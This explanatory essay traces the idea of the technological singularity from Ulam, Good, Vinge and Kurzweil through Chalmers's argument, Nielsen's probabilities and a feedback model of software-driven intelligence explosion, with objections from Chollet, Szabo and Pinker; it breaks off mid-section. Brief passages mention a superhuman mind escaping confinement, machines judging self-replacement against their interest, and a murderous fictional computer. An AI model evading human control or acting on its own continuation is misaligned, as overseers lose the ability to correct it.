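# Why some leading researchers take the technological singularity seriously, and how the public receives the idea

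## What is the singularity, and why does it sound implausible?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to predict or follow. The cause is usually proposed to be an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one at an increasing rate. A handful of mathematicians, novelists and inventors developed the idea during the second half of the twentieth century, mostly with little attention from others. Some leading AI researchers now defend it, but many people still find it absurd when they first hear of it.

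The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. The function 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and at zero it has no value. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Physicists borrowed the term for the centre of a black hole, where their equations break down in a similar way.

### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" was first applied to human history in an obituary of John von Neumann, the mathematician whose basic design for a computer is still in use. He died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave the conversation one sentence in a long memoir, without a date or any mention of thinking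 machines. Some later writers print that sentence as von Neumann's own words, though Ulam did not claim to be quoting him.

The idea's link to intelligent machines has a separate origin. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, thought it probable that machines, once they had begun to think, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists this remark early in a timeline of such warnings. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes under Turing during the Second World War, described how this might happen. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then, for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask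 it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop "explosively", meaning far faster than ever before. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have an upper limit, but thought this unlikely.

The version that people quote came three years later, when *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of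 the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the event its present name in the 1980s. His fullest statement of the idea was *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. In it he expected that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era" would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up" together with their users, from close connections between people and machines, or from biologists improving the brain directly. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, but Vinge saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the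 singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would merely get a glut of technical riches.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of text-recognition software and electronic synthesizers, brought the idea to a mass readership. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) started instead from historical trends. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technology, like biological evolution, builds on its own earlier results, so progress multiplies by a constant factor in each period, whereas most people expect it to add a constant amount. He estimated that the rate of innovation doubles every ten years, and concluded from this that the twenty-first century would bring roughly twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

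The figure can be reproduced by crediting each decade with the rate it reaches by its end, which gives a total for the century of 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate climbs smoothly within each decade, the total is nearer 15,000 years, so the exact number is not reliable. Both totals assume that the rate doubles every decade, and Kurzweil's broadest support for that doubling was a set of lists of milestones in the history of life and technology. The science writer Adam Becker (2025), in "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of *More Everything Forever*, objects that people remember recent events in more detail than remote ones, so a list of remembered milestones will seem to speed up towards the present whether or not anything did.

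Kurzweil forecast that computers would pass the Turing test, holding a conversation that nobody could tell from a human one, by the end of the 2020s, and that the singularity would come in 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he chose the later date for the singularity because machines of the early 2030s would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough, whereas by the mid-2040s each year's new computing capacity would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. The publisher's page for his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, repeats both forecasts, with AI exceeding human level by the end of this decade and minds merging with machines by 2045.

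### Three claims under one name

These writers did not all mean the same thing by "singularity". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who defends Good's version, complained in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that people were combining separate theses into "Singularity paste", and he distinguished between them.

Kurzweil argues that technical change accelerates steadily, along a curve smooth enough to forecast from. He illustrates this with a lake whose lily pads double in number every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than one per cent of the water and goes on holiday. After seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, they cover the whole lake and the fish are dead. Such a curve has a finite value at every date, as Kurzweil concedes, so strictly speaking it contains no singularity, and the "rupture" exists only for people who cannot keep up.

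Vinge argues that past some point the future becomes unpredictable. This depends more on intelligence than on speed, because nobody can work out in advance what a mind greater than their own will do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To predict Deep Blue's exact moves, a person would have to play as well as it did. But a spectator could still have predicted that it would beat most opponents, so a milder version of the thesis is possible, in which people can predict some of the future's outline but not its details.

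Good's thesis is that intelligent machines could design still more intelligent ones. This could be true even if technology had advanced slowly for decades before the right machine appeared, and steady exponential growth would not prove it.

The modest forms of these theses support one another, but Yudkowsky points out in his essay that the strong forms contradict one another. For example, a forecaster who extends the present trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds, arriving somewhere along the way, will neither speed up the trend, as Good would expect, nor make the forecast worthless, as Vinge would. The three thinkers' own views overlap more than the strong theses do. Vinge based his claim of unpredictability on Good's idea of runaway self-improvement, and Kurzweil also expects machines to redesign themselves.

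Most researchers now debate Good's mechanism, whichever of these names they use. The philosopher David Chalmers (2012) treats "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms for a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. In an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked how likely it was that, once AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The research group Forethought has since divided the loop into three parts in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*: AI that improves AI software, AI that improves chip technology, and AI that improves chip production. Software has the shortest delays, because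 training a new model takes less time than building a factory. Claims in this form are definite enough for evidence to count for or against them, which is hard to say of the claim that there will be a rupture in the fabric of history.

### Four terms

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all fields. The simplest version is a human mind running faster. At a million times normal speed, it would experience nearly two years every minute, and Vinge doubted that anyone could keep it confined for long. But he called this only "weak" superhumanity. He suggested that a dog's mind running at the same speed might not reach a single human insight in a thousand years. A strongly superhuman mind would exceed people roughly as people exceed dogs, and it would have thoughts that people could not reach however much time they had.

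Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI system improves its successors with little or no human help. Becker rejects the idea but illustrates it fairly. In his example, people need thirty years to build the first machine as capable as themselves, and would need sixty more to build a better one. They give the second job to the machine, which thinks faster and finishes in a year, or in a few days. The better machine then designs its own successor even faster. A programmer who uses an AI assistant to write code more quickly is not yet an example, because the programmer still chooses the goal and checks the result.

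Survey researchers need a more exact term than "human-level AI", and they usually use high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Grace and colleagues defined it as arriving "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition excludes tasks where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury. It also concerns what is feasible, whether or not it is adopted. If machines could outperform surgeons at lower cost, that part of the test would be met even if every hospital kept its surgeons. "Every task" is a strict condition, so a system that proved theorems brilliantly but could not install the wiring in a house would not qualify.

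A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, and is best read as a spread of probabilities. The combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A year earlier the 50 per cent date had been 2060, so people in the field would say that timelines had shortened by thirteen years.

### Why a first hearing provokes disbelief

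Disbelief is common enough that Kurzweil gave it a section of his book, called "The Criticism from Incredulity". Much of it is a response to the scale of the predictions. Vinge wrote that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen in the next century. Kurzweil promises that people will live as long as they want, and that intelligence will then spread out from Earth and reorganise the matter of the universe. Becker reports that he also plans to recreate his dead father from fifty boxes of papers, some DNA from the grave and the memories of those who knew him. Someone who doubts any one of these ideas will tend to distrust the rest, including Good's much narrower claim about machines that design machines. Becker also describes an instinctive objection that there should be some sign of such an enormous change, yet ordinary life looks much as it did last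 year.

The singularity also resembles science fiction, and this is no coincidence. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) calls superintelligence a staple of the genre and HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001*, its most famous case. Fiction described the mechanism first. John W. Campbell published a story in 1932 about computers that design more advanced computers. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), mathematicians build an electronic brain that helps design a more complicated one, and so on through ten steps, until no human can check the machines that run the world economy. Vinge himself put the singularity into a novel, *Marooned in Realtime*, seven years before he presented it at NASA's symposium. The association makes some computer scientists want to change the subject. Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, told Popular Science in *What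 happens if AI grows smarter than humans?* that it is more exciting to talk about reaching a "science-fiction goal" than about AI's present faults, such as racist or false output. He added that the singularity has no consistent definition that anyone could test.

To other listeners, the singularity sounds like religious prophecy, because the forecast includes a date, a transformation that affects everyone and, in Kurzweil's version, a victory over death. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of his later book, makes the comparison in its title. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan wrote that he was astonished by smart people who believe "things I find preposterous", and compared Yudkowsky with a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Yudkowsky had parodied this reaction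 in the 2007 essay, where someone dismisses the idea as "geek religion".

The singularity also sounds implausible to people who remember earlier predictions, because 2045 seems to them like the next date in a series. Good's predicted date of 1978 passed, and so did the end of the century. In 1993 Vinge acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and he named specific years so that his own forecast could not be postponed indefinitely. In 2009 Kurzweil said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, which Becker notes "doesn't seem to have worked out".

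## What argument makes researchers take it seriously?

The argument behind the forecasts doesn't include a date, so a missed date counts against the person who predicted it but doesn't refute the argument. The argument goes in a few steps from the claim that machines can equal people to the claim that they will far exceed them, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a step that fails.

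### Good's argument, and two gaps in it

Good's machine would outdo every person at everything, including designing machines, and he thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers (2010) fills in the missing steps in *The Singularity*. If the machine designs better than people do, it can design something better than the best machine people could design. People designed the machine, so it can design something better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so can each one after that.

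One gap in this argument is that Good compared his machine with individuals ("any man however clever"). A large organisation would probably build the first such machine, and the machine could outperform each of its engineers without outperforming all of them together. The usual answer is that software can be copied. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that soon after AI can do all of AI research, the available computers will run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

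The other gap, which is harder to close, is that Good's argument doesn't establish how much better each machine is than the last. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 per cent gain in intelligence that yields a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in that series improves on its maker, as Good said it would, yet intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it started. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink this quickly, and most of the technical dispute is about whether they would.

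Chalmers also separates Good's idea from a "speed explosion", in which researchers think faster without becoming more intelligent. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described this in 1985, and Yudkowsky restated it in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the entire sequence fits into four years. The laws of physics would keep the speed finite, but Chalmers sees no sign that human brains are anywhere near the limit.

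### Chalmers's three premises

To see what an opponent would have to deny, Chalmers breaks the argument into three premises and gives each a name:

- Equivalence: before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
- Extension: soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- Amplification: soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

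The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, complained that Chalmers refused to define these levels when he presented the argument in a talk. The published paper does define them. It measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so a machine that produced superintelligent results would qualify whether or not it was conscious. The timing is deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

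Chalmers offers two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a physical machine, so a close enough simulation of it would behave as a person does, and there seems to be no barrier in principle to building one. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. Several well-known philosophers and physicists disagree. Roger Penrose, for example, thinks the brain depends on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build machines that use those processes too. John Searle objects that a perfect simulation might still have no mind, but this doesn't count against equivalence, which is defined by behaviour. The remaining objection is that a non-physical mind steers the brain in ways nobody could copy. Chalmers sees little evidence for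 this but doesn't consider the question closed.

The extension premise depends on how people first reach human-level AI, so it is less trivial than it may seem from the way other computer products improve. It requires an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction doesn't qualify, because it produces human-level intelligence every day but doing it more carefully doesn't produce greater intelligence. Simulating a brain has the same limit, since a more accurate copy of a person is still only as intelligent as that person. Chalmers thought that machine learning would qualify, because its users could improve the learning algorithm or prolong the training.

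The evidence has supported him on this point. Eth and Davidson describe GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as basically a larger version of GPT-2 trained with more computing power and more data. GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation, translate and write working code. An opponent can still argue that the method will stop working just at the human level, or that human intelligence happens to be the highest possible. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible, since it would be a strange coincidence for evolution to have reached the limit so recently.

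The amplification step is Good's intelligence explosion, but Chalmers states the assumption that Good left out. This assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that a machine that is more intelligent by some proportion will be better at designing intelligent machines by at least the same proportion. He doesn't need it to hold forever. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, then 49 generations are enough, and the conclusion would still follow if the thesis failed at the fiftieth.

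All three premises include the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a law against the research, or a general loss of interest in it. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would reduce the argument to the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. He thinks the most likely defeaters involve motivation. People might decide to stop, or the machines might conclude that creating their own replacements was not in their interest. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not try to prevent such AI, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

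A later part of the paper restates the argument without the word "intelligence", which matters for some of the objections below. An ability G is self-amplifying if systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it. Programming ability is a plausible candidate. If people can create a system with more G than they have themselves, G will rise from one generation to the next. Any other ability H will rise too, provided that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. The argument then rests on two claims about particular abilities, and neither requires ranking animals, people and machines on a single scale. But the claim that H rises with G might be true of only some abilities. Chalmers finds it more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

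### Multiplying the doubts

Few people are certain of any of these steps, but Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, showed that such doubt is usually not a reason to dismiss the conclusion. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), he asks for three probabilities. The first is the chance that people build computers of at least human intelligence within a hundred years. The second is the chance that such computers, if they exist, rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they far exceed people. The third is the chance that this, if it happens, transforms the world beyond recognition. Since each event requires the one before it, the probability of the singularity is the product of the three.

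Someone might give human-level AI a 70 per cent chance, rapid self-improvement a 60 per cent chance if human-level AI arrives, and the great transformation a 40 per cent chance if self-improvement happens. This person has real doubts about every step and thinks the last will probably fail, but their estimates still imply about a one-in-six chance that all three happen (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.17). Most people would take a chance that high seriously if the result would be the largest event in human history.

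Nielsen gave the lowest and highest probabilities he thought a reasonable person could assign to each step, rather than defending particular values. His bounds were 0.1 and 0.9 for human-level AI, the same for self-improvement, and 0.2 and 0.9 for the transformation. Multiplying the three gives a probability between 0.2 per cent and just over 70 per cent. He regards both ends as extreme. More moderate bounds (0.2 to 0.8 for each of the first two, and 0.3 to 0.8 for the last) give a range of about 1 to 50 per cent.

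The result depends almost entirely on the bounds. Multiplying the lowest values allowed, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, gives one in 500, so nobody who accepts the bounds can reach a lower figure, whatever the facts are. Nielsen defends them with research on overconfidence. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time. To give human-level AI a 1 per cent chance, he argues, a person would need a deep insight into how human thought differs from computation, and in 2011 nobody had one. The same goes for 99 per cent. This is a good argument against confident dismissal, but much weaker support for any particular number, because ignorance of how something works doesn't by itself make its probability moderate. The next section considers whether an outlandish claim should start from a much lower figure.

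Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also give too low a result. Each later probability has to assume that the earlier events have already happened, which is hard to do. A person who thinks human-level AI is unlikely because minds are mysterious may apply the same doubt again to self-improvement, and so count it twice. Splitting the scenario into more steps can have a similar effect. Ten steps at 80 per cent each multiply to 11 per cent, even if nobody seriously doubts any of them.

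AI has improved much since Nielsen wrote, and many readers would now raise his first factor. But raising it from 0.7 to 0.95 in the worked example only increases the result from 17 to 23 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt is about self-improvement, which researchers have since expressed as a question about the value of a number.

### The feedback model

If AI systems did all the research on AI and the stock of computer chips stayed fixed, the systems could still get better through improvements in software, which here includes algorithms, training methods and data. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, which speeds up the search for further improvements. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work.

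Eth and Davidson measure the contest with a quantity called r, which is the number of times software doubles in quality each time the cumulative research behind it doubles. Cumulative research is all the work anyone has ever done in the field. They count any change as a doubling of software quality if it raises the research output of the AI systems as much as running twice as many copies on the same chips would.

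Suppose that r is 2. A doubling of cumulative research then buys two doublings of software, so one doubling of software requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41. The next doubling requires another factor of 1.41, on a total that is already 1.41 times as large, and so it takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. But twice the research capacity is now doing that work. Dividing 1.41 by 2 gives 0.71, so the new doubling takes only 71 per cent as long. For any value of r, the ratio of one doubling time to the previous one is

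2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r).

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, and if r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. The following table shows how long ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, would take if the first took six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings |
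|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 511 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |
| 3 | 0.63 | 1.3 years |

With r at 2, the eleventh doubling and the infinitely many after it would together take less than a month. The whole series would fit within about 20 months of the start, so software quality would go to infinity at a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. No real system could do this. Signals take time to cross a chip, and a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs, so r must eventually fall. We can't tell from the model how far software would improve before that happened.

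Eth and Davidson also illustrate the opposing forces with a small example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the same hardware can run two researchers. In the version where progress fizzles, each doubling of the workforce requires three times as many papers as the last, so 2, then 6, then 18. These doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months. In the explosive version, each doubling requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last, so the first takes 2 months, the second takes 1.5, and the total time for all further doublings approaches a limit of eight months from the start. Research gets harder in both versions, but progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

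Even a fizzle could be alarming. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software would be about thirty times better in under a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this with a year's improvement in the best AI systems when they wrote, though that improvement also came partly from more and better chips. Unlike those systems, the ones improving in this scenario would already be able to do all of AI research.

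### What is r?

Researchers estimate r by counting how many times software doubles in the time cumulative research takes to double once. If software doubles twice, r is 2. Eth and Davidson took evidence on software from several fields. In image recognition, for example, the computing power that the best algorithms needed for a given level of performance fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They put the recent doubling time for AI in general at around six months. They measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. They concluded that software has probably been growing faster than research effort, which would put r above 1 and make an explosion possible through software improvements alone.

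The word "probably" is warranted because r is uncertain. In a further study in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden let r start anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, a range that covers every row of the table, with 1.2 as the middle value. At 1.2 there is a fairly slow explosion. If the first doubling took six months, reaching the theoretical limit would take more than four and a half years. If 1.2 is even a modest overestimate, progress would fizzle out instead.

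Better data won't entirely solve the measurement problem. Efficiency is easy to count, but much progress consists of systems doing things that earlier ones could not do at all. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training an existing model to hold a useful conversation and giving it a convenient interface, and Eth and Davidson admit that nobody knows how to express that as a number of doublings. The historical figures also come from years when humans did the research and the supply of computing power kept growing, while the model concerns a period in which neither would be true.

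The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a more sceptical conclusion. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 account of the debate, they found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but it doesn't settle the matter, because ideas also get harder to find in Eth and Davidson's explosive case, and the dispute is over how quickly this happens.

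### Diminishing returns

Critics often raise diminishing returns as if defenders had overlooked them. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed the ARC series of reasoning tests, argued in a 2017 essay that science is already a self-improving system. Its discoveries lead to better instruments and better-trained scientists, which lead to more discoveries. The number of people and amount of money devoted to science have grown exponentially, but in Chollet's judgement it advances at a roughly steady pace. He expects self-improving AI to face the same diminishing returns.

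The philosopher David Thorstad supports his argument with economic evidence, including a study of computer chips by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research on chips has become much less productive per person.

In the feedback model, however, the same eighteenfold increase implies that r for chips was about 5. The increase is a little over four doublings of research effort. Chip density doubled roughly every two years over the four decades or so that the study covers, which makes about twenty doublings, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of density. Returns did diminish, but far too slowly to have prevented an explosion if chips had been able to design their successors unaided. AI software is a different technology, and r may not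 be high there, but the chip example shows that whether diminishing returns prevent an explosion depends on how fast they diminish. Chollet's comparison has a similar weakness, since whether science advances steadily or exponentially depends on how one measures the size of a discovery, and there is no agreed unit.

### Computing power and experiments

A better objection is that AI research takes more than thinking, because each idea has to be tested by training a model, which uses chips. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips may spend most of their time waiting for results. The writer Ramez Naam, whose case Noahpinion also summarises, argues that faster progress will require exponentially more computing power and money, and that large groups of AI agents working together achieve less than many people believe. Training time is also a limit. If each new generation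 of models takes months to train, researchers can't produce ten generations in one summer, however clever they are.

Eth and Davidson accept that both bottlenecks would slow progress, but argue that better algorithms also relieve them. Algorithmic advances have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so further advances could let the same chips complete more experiments and train a model of a given quality in less time. Eth and Davidson add that the supply of chips would not really stay fixed. They assume it does only to find out whether software improvements alone could produce an explosion.

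The reply is plausible, but it has less evidence behind it than the reply about diminishing returns. Efficiency improved quickly, but the computing power used to train the leading systems was growing about fourfold a year at the same time. The researchers might have had the same new ideas anyway, or they might have needed the ever larger experiments they could afford. If they needed the experiments, estimates based on the number of researchers make r look higher than it would be with fixed hardware. In addition, a company that uses an efficiency gain to shorten its next training run can't use the same gain to train a more capable model.

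### One task at a time

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist best known for his early work on digital contracts, makes the more basic objection that machines take over particular operations one after another, rather than acquiring general intelligence. They took over arithmetic first, then logic, then accounting, then typesetting. Growth in each is exponential at first, then levels off as it nears physical limits. Mental arithmetic was once a leading sign of intelligence, and machines now do quadrillions of sums for each one a person does, without the wider consequences Good predicted. Szabo thinks this pattern will continue because a modern economy rewards specialisation. Even if someone built a general intelligence, he argues, a collection of specialised machines would beat it in the market.

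Szabo's description of computing was fair when he wrote it, before the present generation of language models, but it fits today's AI badly. A single model can now translate, write poems, forecast political events and write code, often without specific training in each skill. The description also underestimates what one specialised ability could do. If machines mastered AI research as they mastered arithmetic, it would be the first of Szabo's operations to produce better machines for all the others, which would make it a candidate for what Chalmers calls G.

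Szabo's other point, which has lasted better, came from his work with programs that improve by trial and error. They learn only where something can check their attempts. They can evolve an electronic circuit, for example, because a computer can simulate circuits accurately. Most of the world is far harder to simulate, so he expected fast progress in a few areas and slow progress elsewhere. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects an explosion, starts from almost the same observation. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, he argues that AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best wherever it could check its answers and practise thousands of times, as in programming contests and mathematics. He thinks AI research has the same properties. Szabo's principle therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but it implies that one would depend on how reliably a machine can check new ideas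 about AI and how much the experiments cost.

### Is intelligence one thing?

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker denies that "more intelligent than people" is a clear enough idea to extrapolate. He was sceptical of such scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario "AI 2027", challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers debates a spectator sport, and set out his arguments in writing instead.

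Pinker argues, in a passage Alexander quotes in his written answer, that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power. They draw a line from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and extend it to omniscience. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at solving some problems and bad at others. It is also limited by what it knows about the world, which it can learn only through observation and experiment. The philosopher Tim Crane, who takes a related view, told Arnold (2026) in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* that the notion of intelligence is itself a problem and that AI's makers think of it too narrowly.

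Alexander answers that he needs only common sense. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point a GPT model will be more intelligent than people. He reminds Pinker of an argument in 2022, when the psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question, and by the time of the letter an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

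Alexander also cites statistical evidence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call g, and studies have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. AI models show it too. In research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, a single factor accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on tests from grammar to software engineering. Alexander grants that current models are "spiky", with some abilities far ahead of others. But if all the abilities keep rising, even the weakest will eventually pass the human level.

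Alexander illustrates what he thinks is wrong with Pinker's reasoning with a 2017 parody about "super-sized machines", a mock proof that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Its argument is that "larger" has no single meaning, since a snake is long but low and a bubble has a large surface but hardly any substance. Yet a cruise ship is clearly larger than a person, which shows that a word can be vague for close comparisons and still be clear when the difference is great.

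Pinker seems to have conceded part of this in advance. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in September that he admits he underestimated how capable language models would become. But he still holds his main point, and Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, answered Alexander at great length in November. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written as a letter from the novelist, gives him a point for "calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir". Robbins's Rand asks what the machine is supposed to be smarter at.

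The argument for an explosion only needs machines to get smarter at AI research. Chalmers's version with G and H doesn't require a general scale of intelligence, and neither does the feedback model, in which r measures only the output of research. So even if Pinker is right that intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, the explosion in research ability could still happen. He could fairly dispute how far its effects would spread. Alexander's single factor is evidence that they would spread widely, because abilities have risen together so far. But AI companies have been adding computing power and training data of every kind at the same time, which would make scores rise together even if the underlying skills had little to do with one another. Chalmers's premises also don't require a machine to know everything, only to be much better than people at finding things out. If it has to run experiments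 to do so, Pinker's claim about the limits of knowledge becomes another form of the objection about computing power and experiments, which may be stronger in biology or economics than in software.

### Which disputes evidence can settle

Some of this disagreement is about definitions. If a machine outperforms people at most tasks but fails at a few, no experiment will settle whether to call it "more intelligent." Whether a machine that behaves intelligently has a mind is a deeper question, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer.

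Researchers need evidence to determine the value of r, how scarce computing power affects research, and whether progress in AI research carries over to other fields. A company could learn something about the effect of scarce computing power by giving similar teams different amounts of hardware and comparing what they discover.

People disagree about what the early evidence on automation shows. Naam argues that OpenAI's own data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, and that there is no sign yet of faster progress. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal research and found that progress had accelerated in late 2025. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Noahpinion warns that this finding depends on private data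 and on Anthropic's own scale of AI ability, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. More data on the pace of progress could resolve the disagreement.

An acceleration would not prove that r is above 1, though. Patel calculates that an automated researcher working around the clock at ten times human speed would do about fifty times as much in a week as a person does. If he is right, the first doubling after full automation will be very short. But how long each doubling takes relative to the one before depends only on r, not on the speed of the researchers. Progress would therefore look much the same at first whether it was going to keep accelerating or slow down, and the later doublings would be the first clear evidence of which was happening.

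Noahpinion doubts that the distinction matters as much as both sides suppose. In 2023 the best models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later they were solving problems no human mathematician had solved, and nobody counts those three years as an intelligence explosion. If ordinary progress continues at that rate, AI will exceed people in most fields within fairly few years, even if r is well below 1. Chalmers allowed decades for each of his last two steps, so human engineers improving AI in the usual way might bring about the outcome he describes on that schedule without an explosion.

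## How much should a claim's strangeness count against it?

Someone who finds no fault in Good's argument may still refuse to believe its conclusion, and often that is reasonable. Most people have met an investment scheme or a miracle diet whose promoter could answer every question, and they were right to walk away without finding the mistake. There are far more strange claims than anyone has time to check, and most of them are false.

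The absurdity heuristic is the habit of rejecting a claim because it sounds strange, without examining the argument for it. Many of the people who write about the heuristic take the singularity seriously, but even they don't call it a simple mistake. The reference entry *Absurdity heuristic* on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, describes it as normally very useful for detecting nonsense. A more careful version is the outside view, which judges a claim by how often claims of the same kind have proved true. Prophecies that give a date for the end of ordinary human life do badly on that test.

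### Horgan and the closet goblins

The intelligence and eminence of the claim's believers prove little by themselves if talent in one subject doesn't protect people from error in another. John Horgan compared Yudkowsky to the geneticist Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health. Collins's scientific judgement was good enough for that job, but he still held a belief about the Resurrection that Horgan finds preposterous.

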